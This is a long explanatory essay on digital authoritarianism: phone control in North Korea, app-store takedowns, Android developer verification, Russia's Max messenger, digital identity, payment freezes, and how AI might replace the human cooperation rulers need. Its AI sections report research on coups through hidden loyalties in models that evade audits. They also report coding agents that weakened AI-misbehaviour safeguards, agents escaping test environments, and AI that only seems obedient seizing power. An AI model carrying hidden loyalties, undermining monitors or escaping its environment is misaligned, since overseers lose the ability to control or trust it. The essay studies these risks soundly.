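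The NSA has two conflicting jobs, protecting American networks and eavesdropping on foreign ones. According to *Crypto Won't Save You Either* (Gutmann, 2016), its Bullrun programme, which Snowden's leaks exposed, spent $250 million to $300 million a year on defeating encryption. An agency that knew how to exploit the new flaws could read traffic that its owners thought was safe, until they switched encryption methods. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done so, and by urging a faster switch it is shortening the time in which it could. A less scrupulous government with the same knowledge could have kept quiet.

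Independent engineers can adopt the new standards without knowing what was wrong with the old ones, but they will find it harder to look for the next flaw themselves. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards deny that help to criminals and secret police, but also to volunteers who want to test a messaging app's encryption before dissidents rely on it.

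## Tying daily life to controlled devices, identity and payments

Encryption only helps people who can install an app that uses it. Phone makers and app stores largely decide which software a phone will run, and many people now need one to prove who they are, receive money and deal with officials. A government that controls phones, identity or payments doesn't have to hunt for people who refuse its terms, because refusing already cuts them off from things they need.

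### North Korea's phones

North Korea has gone furthest. Its smartphones connect to a closed national network instead of the internet and run a version of Android that state engineers have altered. An escapee said he had needed stamps from the police and the security agency to get a phone, and had waited about three months.

*Project Reveal*, a 2022 study by Williams and Schiess, examined two recent North Korean devices. The phone checks each incoming file for a digital signature and deletes the file if it has no valid one. The government makes one kind of signature with a secret 2,048-bit RSA key, using the same kind of mathematics that protects private messages elsewhere. Phones hold only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The phone itself makes the other kind, for photos and recordings its owner creates, and ties it to that phone's identity number.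 A smuggled South Korean film therefore won't play, and a home video normally won't open on a friend's phone.

The phones also take screenshots that the owner cannot delete. Williams and Schiess describe these as random, but a phone the BBC obtained in late 2024 took one every five minutes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *North Korea’s Secret Surveillance Through Smartphones Exposed*. That phone also censored South Korean slang as the user typed.

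Users have found some ways around this. Two escapees described rooting a phone, which meant connecting it to a laptop by USB and tricking it into accepting a Chinese program that gave them full control. The state had helped train the people who did this. Some were computer science students, and others were programmers who had worked in China and smuggled the tools home. One escapee guessed that under 10% of people had tried rooting, and the other that about 30% of the university students he knew had. Many only wanted a game or a photo filter, or to delete the screenshots so that a used phone would look newer and sell for more.

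Williams and Schiess also analysed an official Windows program that signs files as the phone itself would. It contains the signing keys and needs only the target phone's 15-digit identity number. Its signatures worked on devices from 2014 to 2019, so the state had apparently not changed the keys in that time. In principle, anyone with a copy of the program could sign a foreign film for a friend's phone.

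The state responded to rooting by closing the USB route, apparently in 2017 or 2018, and by passing a law in 2020 that punishes rooting with at least three months of forced labour. Williams and Schiess judge that the state's grip does not appear to be slipping, which fits the evidence better than the claim in 38 North's *Project Reveal* (2022) that their research shows new ways in which the people are winning. The hack was passed by hand among people with computers and technical skill, and new phones left the factory with the USB route already closed.

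### When a government asks an app store

In most countries, iPhone owners can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store, so a government that wants an app removed needs to persuade only one company. In 2021 Russian authorities threatened Apple's and Google's local staff with prosecution, and both companies removed an app that opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team used to recommend candidates.

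In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department complained. Sellers (2026) reports in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* that Apple has since said it acted on concerns about agents' safety after a fatal shooting at an immigration office in Dallas, including concerns that the Trump administration raised. Tsai (2025) points out in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* that ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so removal would eventually make it unusable. People who already had the app could keep it, but they couldn't update it or move it to a new phone. HKmap Live, a map of police movements that Apple removed during the Hong Kong protests of 2019, still had a website that people could add to their home screens. A web version is an easy defence for developers, although a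 government that filters the network can block that too.

### Google's rule for Android developers

Android owners have long been able to sideload apps, meaning install them from a website or an independent store. In August 2025 Google (2025) announced that from September 2026 every app installed on certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would have to come from a verified developer. It later narrowed the first stage, and since 30 September 2026 the rule has covered only apps from seven large stores in those countries, including Google Play and Samsung's store. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Google’s new Android sideloading rules are live* that phones there already block all apps from unverified developers, but Google says in its *Frequently asked questions* that direct sideloading is not yet affected. Google plans to extend the rule to all apps on certified devices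 worldwide in 2027.

A developer must pay $25 and give Google a government ID to register fully. This is meant to stop scammers who talk people into installing malware and return under a new name each time Google removes it. Google says malware is 90 times more common in sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to daily.dev's *Android developer verification*.

Under the current plan, Android owners can opt out of the 2027 rule, though the process is slow. The campaign Keep Android Open is wrong to say there will be "no opt-out". An owner can turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours, after which the phone will accept unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. People can also install such apps from a computer without waiting, and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing ID.

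The 24-hour wait stops a scammer who has a victim on the phone, but it could also keep a protester from installing an unregistered circumvention tool in time if they learn in the afternoon that the government will cut the network that evening. Registered tools would install as usual, but their developers would have to tell Google who they are, and a government could then press Google to reveal their names or block the tools. Google says the checks will not run on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, which have long included Iran. People in Uganda or Russia would not have that protection.

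Some engineers are refusing to take part. Mehta (2026) reports in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* that the developers of NewPipe, a popular open-source YouTube app, won't register and are teaching users the workarounds. Sharma (2026) reports in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect* that the rule doesn't apply to LineageOS, a free version of Android without Google's services. But owners have to install LineageOS themselves on a supported model, and some banking apps don't run on phones that Google hasn't certified.

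### Russia's compulsory messenger

Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers to preinstall Max, a messenger made by the Russian company VK, on every smartphone and tablet. Noviny.sk's *Nová ruská superaplikácia Max vyvoláva obavy. Môže sledovať, čo robia používatelia* (2026) describes how Max combines messages, payments and access to state services. The authorities have blocked Signal and WhatsApp, and in March 2026 they began blocking Telegram on a mass scale. Russians increasingly need Max to use government services, even to enrol a child in school.

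For InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), researchers spent nine weeks reading the app's traffic before it was encrypted. Max has no end-to-end encryption, so VK can read every message. The app also uploads the user's whole address book. VK can switch functions on or off for a single account from its servers, without an update or any visible sign, so the same version may work very differently for two people. InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the state had used any of this against a particular person.

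When Max detects a VPN on the phone, it can show a full-screen order to turn the VPN off, so the user has to choose between independent news and state services. InterSecLab suggests running the VPN on a home router, where Max doesn't detect it, or keeping Max in a separate profile or on a second phone. People can keep using a VPN this way, but VK can still read what they write in Max.

The Russian state has made Max hard to avoid, but it hasn't made people give up Telegram. Коммерсантъ's *Max в третьем квартале заработал 700 млн рублей* (2026) reports that VK puts Max's daily audience at 90 million, up from about 22 million a year earlier. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp* рвануло вверх* (2026) reports that Telegram's monthly users on Android phones in Russia rose from 91 million to 114 million in the year to September 2026, while WhatsApp's fell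 from 82 million to 57.9 million. Russia has roughly 145 million people, so tens of millions of them probably use both Max and Telegram.

Apple can limit Max's distribution on iPhones. Xinhua's *Apple removes apps of Russian social media giant VK from App Store* (2026) reports that Apple removed Max in June 2026 and VK's other apps later that month, and that a Kremlin spokesman complained the decision affected tens of millions of people. The removal doesn't affect Android phones that come with Max, but it gives Moscow another reason to promote RuStore, the Russian app store that it already requires on new phones.

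### Digital identity and age checks

Whoever issues an identity document can withhold it, which is more serious when the document is digital and many services check the same database. *How Freedom Tech Is Pushing Back Against Digital Authoritarianism*, a 2026 Forbes article, lists India's Aadhaar, Europe's digital identity wallet and Britain's age checks as tools of digital control, although the consequences of refusing them are very different.

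Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and well over a billion Indians have one. It lets people without a birth certificate open a bank account and helps the government pay benefits directly and remove duplicate claims. But a poor household that fails the identity check can lose food. In a large randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, economists found that stricter checks did not by themselves reduce theft from the food ration system, and that they cut rations by about 10% for people who had not already registered an ID. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare and taxes, but stopped banks and phone companies from demanding it.

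European law makes the digital wallet voluntary and prohibits denying people access to services or jobs for not using it. The wallet is supposed to let people prove one fact, such as their age, without showing the rest of their identity. Estonia, which has had digital identity cards since 2002, lets people check many of their records to see which officials have viewed them.

Age checks protect children from pornography and other harmful material. Britain has required them on pornography sites since July 2025, and Australia has barred under-16s from the main social media platforms since December 2025. Adults who refuse a check lose access to a site, which is much less serious than losing rations. Passing one may require a face scan or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, many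 of whom had sent them to prove their age.

Cryptographers have a better method, called a zero-knowledge proof. A government signs a digital record that includes the holder's date of birth and stores it on the holder's phone. The phone then proves to a website that the record has a valid signature and a birth date more than 18 years ago, without revealing the date, the name or the signature. If engineers build this well, the website can't identify the visitor and the government can't tell which sites the person visits.

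But it doesn't help someone if the government won't issue them a record. It can also tie people more closely to approved phones. In 2025, developers objected to an early version of the EU's age-check app because it was planned to check with Google whether the phone was running approved software.

### Payments that someone can stop

Banks and payment companies can cut off one customer without affecting anyone else. In the Forbes article, Leopoldo López, a Venezuelan opposition leader, says the authorities have kept his movement out of the financial system for years, and Anna Chekhovich, who works with Navalny's foundation, says Russia uses its banks to punish donors and activists.

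Democracies have also cut people off from their money. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers against truckers blocking central Ottawa, and banks froze about 280 accounts without court orders. The accounts held roughly C$8 million, and the banks released most of them within days. Almost two years later a federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably and that the freezes had violated the constitution.

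The alternatives differ in who can block a payment and who can see it:

| Money | Who can stop one person's payments | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Nobody at a distance | The people present |
| Bank account | The bank, or a government that gives it orders | The bank, and officials with access |
| Central bank digital currency | The central bank or the company running the wallet | Depends on the design |
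| Dollar stablecoin, such as Tether's | The issuer, which can freeze coins | Everyone, but by address rather than name |
| Bitcoin in the owner's own wallet | Nobody directly, though exchanges can refuse to convert it | Everyone, but by address rather than name |
| Ecash, such as Cashu | The issuer can refuse everyone, but can't recognise one person's coins | The issuer sees amounts but not who paid whom |

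A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money that the central bank owes directly to the holder, as it does with banknotes. Critics fear that a government could use one to see every purchase, make money expire or block the purchase of certain goods. So far governments have struggled to get people to use these currencies. The International Monetary Fund found that 98.5% of wallets for Nigeria's eNaira went unused in a typical week in the currency's first year. By late 2025 China's digital yuan had 230 million personal wallets and about 3.5 billion recorded payments, or roughly 15 per wallet over about six years. Alipay, WeChat Pay and similar Chinese apps handle about 3.5 billion payments in a day or two.

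Those apps already require real names and must obey the Chinese government, so a CBDC adds less to the government's power than critics suggest. It would add much more if cash also disappeared. The European Central Bank promises that its planned digital euro will work offline with cash-like privacy, and that nobody will be able to restrict what people buy with it.

Bitcoin lets people send money without a bank. Thousands of computers keep copies of one public list of payments, and anyone who holds the secret key for an address can spend its coins. The Canadian truckers' supporters turned to bitcoin after the government moved against their bank donations. They raised about 21 bitcoins, worth nearly a million US dollars, and organisers passed most of them to truckers. Police sent a list of addresses to exchanges, the companies that swap bitcoin for ordinary money, and told them not to deal with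 those on it. When a court ordered the wallet maker Nunchuk to freeze funds, the company replied that it couldn't, because only its users held the keys.

Bitcoin is easy to trace because its list of transactions is public. Once an exchange has connected an address to a customer's identity, investigators can follow the coins forwards and backwards. In 2022 US agents seized about 94,000 of the 120,000 bitcoins that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex six years earlier. They had followed the coins through many transactions and found the keys in a suspect's online storage account. Bitcoin donations to a dissident can be traced in the same way.

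Few people use bitcoin for everyday payments, even when their government encourages it. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021 and gave $30 to each citizen who downloaded the state's wallet. In a university survey, about 92% of Salvadorans said they had not used bitcoin in 2024. Bitcoin matters more to people who have been cut off by banks. In 2020, a Nigerian women's group that supported protests against police violence turned to bitcoin donations after it lost access to its bank accounts. The Forbes article describes activists who use bitcoin for similar reasons but gives no figures for how many rely on it.

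Cashu revives an idea that the cryptographer David Chaum published in the early 1980s, in which an issuer, called a mint, signs digital coins without seeing them. In the simplest version, the mint has a public RSA key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. The user picks a random coin, turns it into a number m, picks another random number r, and sends the mint a disguised version:

m × rᵉ (mod n)

The mint takes payment and signs by raising this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The user divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a number the mint has never seen. When someone spends the coin, the mint can check the signature and confirm that the coin is unspent, but it can't tell who withdrew it. Cashu does the same with different mathematics. But the mint holds the bitcoins that back the coins, so its operator could steal them or the police could seize them. Users can limit the damage by keeping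 small sums at several mints.

### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a collection of databases and blacklists, and much of it concerns companies, such as food producers that have broken safety rules. People outside China often describe it as one score that the state gives every citizen, but no such national score exists. They confuse it with two other things. Some cities tried points schemes for residents, and in 2019 the national planning agency said they could use such scores for rewards but not for punishments. Ant, the company behind Alipay, also ran a voluntary rating called Sesame Credit that could, for example, let a customer rent a bicycle without a deposit.

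Chinese courts publish a blacklist of people who they say could obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but have not. The several million people on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, because sellers check each buyer's identity number. Most are ordinary debtors, but in 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu found that he could not book a flight because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case. A list and a compulsory identity check were enough to stop him, just as false health codes were enough to stop the bank depositors in Henan.

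### What separates convenience from control

The same identity check can help a poor family claim benefits or keep a journalist off a plane. Dall'Agnola (2024), in *Illiberal Technologies*, separates "digital illiberalism", which limits people's freedom but leaves democratic institutions standing, from "digital authoritarianism", which removes accountability. She says the illiberal kind usually targets particular groups while the authoritarian kind covers everyone, and so suggests that China's monitoring of Uyghurs could count as illiberal. But the number of people affected is a poor test, because Uyghurs in Xinjiang are a minority and still have almost no way to challenge what the state does to them. A more useful test is what people can do after a company or an official refuses them.

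Courts gave Canadians, Indians and some American app developers recourse. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government settled a lawsuit over its demands that Apple remove Eyes Up, another app for tracking immigration enforcement. A judge had found that the demands probably violated the developer's right to free speech. Russians who object to Max have no comparable recourse. But courts are slow, and a ruling that arrives a year later is of little use to people who needed the app to report where agents were that day.

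Competition is limited because Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all smartphones. EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones since 2024, but Apple still checks every app before anyone can install it.

People with a legal right to an alternative don't have to win a court case or find a competing service. Most Norwegian shops have to accept cash, so a Norwegian whose bank account is frozen can still buy food with banknotes. Swedish shops may refuse cash, and many do. The same applies to identity and phones. If a Russian school had to enrol children on paper, their parents could do without Max even if they didn't know what a VPN was.

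## Whether rulers would still need people's cooperation

A government can make an app or an identity number compulsory, but it still needs technicians to run the databases, officials to cut off those who refuse, and soldiers to arrest those who protest. If enough of these people stop working, the ruler risks losing control.

In October 1989 East Germany's government wanted to end the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig and openly threatened to use firearms. On October 9 at least 70,000 people marched anyway, and the 8,000 security forces sent to meet them withdrew, according to *October 9, 1989*, an account by the Museum in der Runden Ecke, which occupies the city's former Stasi offices. Activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both marchers and security forces to avoid violence. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur warned three local Communist officials that shooting could start a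 civil war, and they prepared a statement calling for calm, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. According to the museum, Leipzig's police chief suggested the retreat. People later argued over how much credit Egon Krenz, the national security chief, deserved. The party leader Erich Honecker quit nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall fell a month after it, according to the timeline in BBC News' *East Germany 1989*.

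Technicians have had similar power. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of the year output had fallen from nearly six million barrels a day to well under one million. The strike cut off the government's main source of income, and soldiers could guard the oilfields but not run them at near the normal rate. The Shah left the country in January 1979.

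Refusing to carry out a ruler's orders fails when the ruler can find someone else to do it. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him, and a court later sent him to prison for five years. Other officers led the army into the city, where it killed at least hundreds of people.

Refusing is legally risky in democracies too. *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes how confused American law becomes when a senior commander disobeys an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. In late 2025, six US politicians made a video about when service members should disobey orders. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* notes that the video's content matched the government's own published position, yet there was a proposal to recall one of them, Senator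 Mark Kelly, to military service to punish him.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how an AI-enabled coup could work, and argue that even one person could carry one out. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

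Their argument, written in April 2025, assumes AI far beyond what existed then, able to outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking for the same amount of computing. Some of their scenarios also need AI that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Such robots are much further off than advanced hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own risk framework.

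One danger is that AI workers could be openly loyal to a single leader. A president who is the legal head of the armed forces has a plausible reason to demand that military AI obey presidential orders. If developers, during a crisis, train the AI to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, it might carry out an illegal order that many human officers would refuse. Telling the AI to follow the law does not fully solve this, because it would still face the uncertainty that Maurer describes.

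AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought worries most about company executives. An executive whose AI workers obeyed every instruction could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later models until some of them reached the armed forces. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small test models with a narrow hidden loyalty. Outside audits mostly missed it, while checks of the training data caught it. Auditors therefore need to see how a company trained its model, which companies rarely show to outsiders.

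The remaining danger is that only a few people have access to the best AI. It could help them hack, plan and design weapons, even if the army had no autonomous weapons. Forethought estimates that one company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030 if AI became as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. That estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but a workforce a thousand times smaller would still exceed the staff of any intelligence agency.

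| Route to power | Most likely plotter | What it requires | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order military AI to seize power | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous forces that obey one person | Divide command, or require several people to approve large operations |
| Use a hidden loyalty in military AI | Executive of an AI company | Autonomous forces, and a loyalty that auditors miss | Deep audits, and AI from several independent suppliers |
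| Hack military AI | Whoever controls the best hacking AI | Autonomous forces that share the same flaws | Use hacking AI to find and repair those flaws first |
| Build a new force in secret | Head of a company or a state | AI that can design and make weapons with hardly any staff | Government oversight of weapons research and convertible factories |
| Stage an ordinary coup, or dismantle checks step by step | Head of state or officers | A large lead in strategy, propaganda or hacking | Share strategic AI widely and ban its partisan use in government |

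An automated force could be large enough for a coup well before machines can replace most soldiers. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

The people these safeguards restrain may have the power to remove them. Forethought accepts this but expects that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. It also favours measures that one person cannot quietly undo, such as contracts that bind both a company and a government. Another proposal is a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that works even if the AI is disloyal. That would help against a hidden loyalty, but it would not protect against a president who held the only switch.

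### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their influence over governments even if nobody plotted to take it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer governments and economies both deliberately, through actions such as voting, boycotting and striking, and without trying, because states and companies cannot function without their labour and thinking. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

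AI would weaken both kinds as it replaced people. A company that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would face similar pressure. AI companies could then spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that speed up the change. None of these steps requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an illegal act, but the argument depends on AI eventually doing most kinds of work better or more cheaply than people.

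A general strike today can stop nearly all production, because most machines need workers. If AI ran nine-tenths of the economy without human help, the same strike would stop only the other tenth. The state would also depend less on taxing people's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to keep its citizens represented. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable to their people.

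Norway is a counterexample, since it has earned enormous sums from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by settling who controls AI profits while voters still have leverage. But Norway's government has always needed Norwegians as workers and soldiers, so Norway doesn't show that elections would survive if the state no longer needed its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

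The argument is more worrying for people in dictatorships. They have little deliberate control over their government to begin with, so much of their influence comes from the ruler's need for their work. If AI replaced that work, they would lose this influence even if the ruler had no robot soldiers.

### Engineers as a check on power

A system of control depends partly on engineers, who connect incompatible police databases, update the internet filter when circumvention tools change and keep the compulsory messenger running. If they refuse, work slowly or report what they see, the system becomes less effective. A few employees in the right positions can sometimes do more to weaken it this way than many outsiders writing circumvention tools.

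In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse US military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Like Xu, the employees could withdraw their own labour but could not stop others from doing the work. Iran's government likewise replaced the head of Irancell when he objected.

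AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could become a substitute that is always available. OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how far its agents can do its researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
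|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79%, August to October |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | – | 25%, August to October |

Researchers may have changed which jobs they gave the agents, perhaps because they learned which ones agents do well, so the increases do not measure ability alone.

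Because agents complete only 46% of the tasks, the company still needs its engineers. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and success on each were independent, agents would finish the project unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. Even at 95% per task, they would finish only about 60% of projects. Their low success rate on code that runs finished models also matters to a surveillance state, which would need a lot of such code to have AI watch footage from millions of cameras.

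People also still make the main decisions. OpenAI said in September that its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported in August that leading agents performed poorly when a research task had no clearly defined goal. But people's role may be changing quickly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights.

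Engineers' refusal to cooperate loses force long before AI agents can do all their work, because a leader who needs fewer engineers can choose the most loyal ones. Suppose a company is secretly building something illegal and each engineer on the project has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, with 200 engineers, but 82% with ten. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent in one OpenAI survey would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, which suggests how much of the work respondents thought agents could do.

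OpenAI is one of the most automated workplaces in the world, and an interior ministry with old databases and poor records would probably get less from the same agents. The Rundown AI reports a comparable figure for Anthropic, where Claude models led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision. Both laboratories are automating more of their work, but neither can yet do without its staff.

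### Robots and weapons still need people

Software is more advanced than machines that can use force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them. A robot working day and night would then cost under $9,000 a year instead of about $158,000. The cost of robots is therefore unlikely to protect people for long, but robots still have to become good enough to do the work.

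Policing is especially difficult to automate. An officer may have to climb the stairs of a block of flats, get through a door, search a room and take away a struggling person without killing anyone. Police in China use robots, but officers still make the arrests. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot, but an officer controlled the robot remotely.

Weapons are more automated than policing because destroying a target is easier than arresting someone. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack after a pilot has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv without infantry, using ground robots and drones that soldiers operated from a distance. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human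 judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

Requiring a human to approve each attack may not be much of a check. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officials in Leipzig had an afternoon to think and could see the crowd, while someone who approves one name after another on a screen has much less reason or opportunity to refuse.

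No government is known to have a police force or an army that can operate without people. Drones might help a small group hold a capital for a few days, which can be enough for a coup. To govern afterwards, the group would still need people to search homes, guard prisons and repair the drones, and those people could refuse. Their ability to refuse gives the population some protection as long as robots are bad at these jobs.

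### Whether the AI itself would cooperate

AI might also refuse to help. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models tell Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. The guidelines' examples of illegitimate conduct include persecuting dissidents, ignoring court rulings and building hidden loyalties into AI. They suggest judging a bid for power by whether the process is fair and open, and whether anyone can hold the winner to account.

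Many copies of a model refusing together would be a stronger check than scattered human refusals. But a plotter can split a plan into harmless-looking pieces, and telling a power grab from lawful politics is hard even with all the facts, since both involve seeking power. The document's absolute rules limit what Claude does and do not tell it to stop other people. Most importantly, whoever controls a model's training can train it not to refuse. Forethought notes that companies have given some employees "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards. A ruler could demand one of those or retrain an open-weight model, so the refusal ultimately depends on the people and companies who train the AI. Some companies do resist government pressure, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

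AI may also disobey even when nobody wants it to. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, and in November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, according to EconoTimes. A dictator would have good reason to fear such failures in an armed force, but they would not necessarily help the population. Forethought considers a case in which plotters seize power using AI that only seems obedient, then lose that power to the AI.

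Competition between AI developers makes a takeover harder. Rival companies could examine one another's models for hidden loyalties, and an army with several suppliers would not lose all its machines to one disloyal model. If the government merged the leading projects into one, the whole state would depend on a single supplier's AI, and perhaps nobody outside the project would know enough to check it. But even with several companies, one president can put pressure on all those in the same country. Several suppliers may also use one company's AI to design their products, which could then all have the same hidden loyalty.

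A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would still depend on the people who built and maintained it. Software needs repairs when attackers find flaws, and robots need batteries and spare parts. The builders would be fewer than the officers they replaced, so the ruler could watch them more closely and pay them better, but each could do more harm. For example, a company that secretly controlled the army's software would threaten the ruler more than any one general.

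This dependence is greatest for governments that cannot build advanced AI themselves. They can download an open-weight model and keep it even if its maker objects, but robots have to be manufactured and maintained. A small dictatorship that bought robot police from abroad might need far fewer officers of its own, but it would have to stay on good terms with the company that supplied parts and updates, and with that company's government.

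## Who holds the chips and the strongest models

A small dictatorship that bought robot police would depend on its supplier, as does nearly everyone who uses advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make, buy or house that many. Governments with power over those companies could keep AI from a dictator, but also from everyone else.

### How many suppliers there are at each stage

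The machines that print chips have the fewest suppliers. The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell one to China. By late 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of their own, but it had not yet made working chips.

Taiwan's TSMC uses ASML's machines to make about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Samsung and Intel can make similar chips but sell far fewer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips but all rely mainly on TSMC to make them, so a blockade of Taiwan would hurt all four. Three companies make nearly all of the fast memory these chips need.

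Nvidia designs more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93% of that came from data centres.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

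All five companies are American. Everyone else, including all Chinese companies, shares the remaining 29%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the true Chinese share is uncertain because the estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. The estimates also record who owns a chip, not where it is. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips outside China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all the computing power used to train notable models.

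A newcomer would have to catch up with companies that are still buying chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet together plan as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune listed in October, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI wrote in May that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that stopped buying chips for two years would lose roughly nine-tenths of its share of the total.

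The companies that own the chips often don't build the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
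| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million units. Together, these five leading laboratories used around 6 million units, or about 30% of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million units. Much of the rest runs services such as advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing. An owner could move some of it to other work, including surveillance, without buying more chips.

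OpenAI's chip fleet grew about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 103,000 units at the end of 2023. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and, more recently, SpaceX, both of which compete with it. Either company could try to weaken Anthropic by declining to renew its contract, though it would lose a very large customer.

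Few companies have frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. It lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the others working on advanced models. The leaders also have models that the public cannot use. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered December's encryption flaws while testing unreleased models, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model when it announced the model in April 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead such models are.

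| Layer | Number of suppliers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
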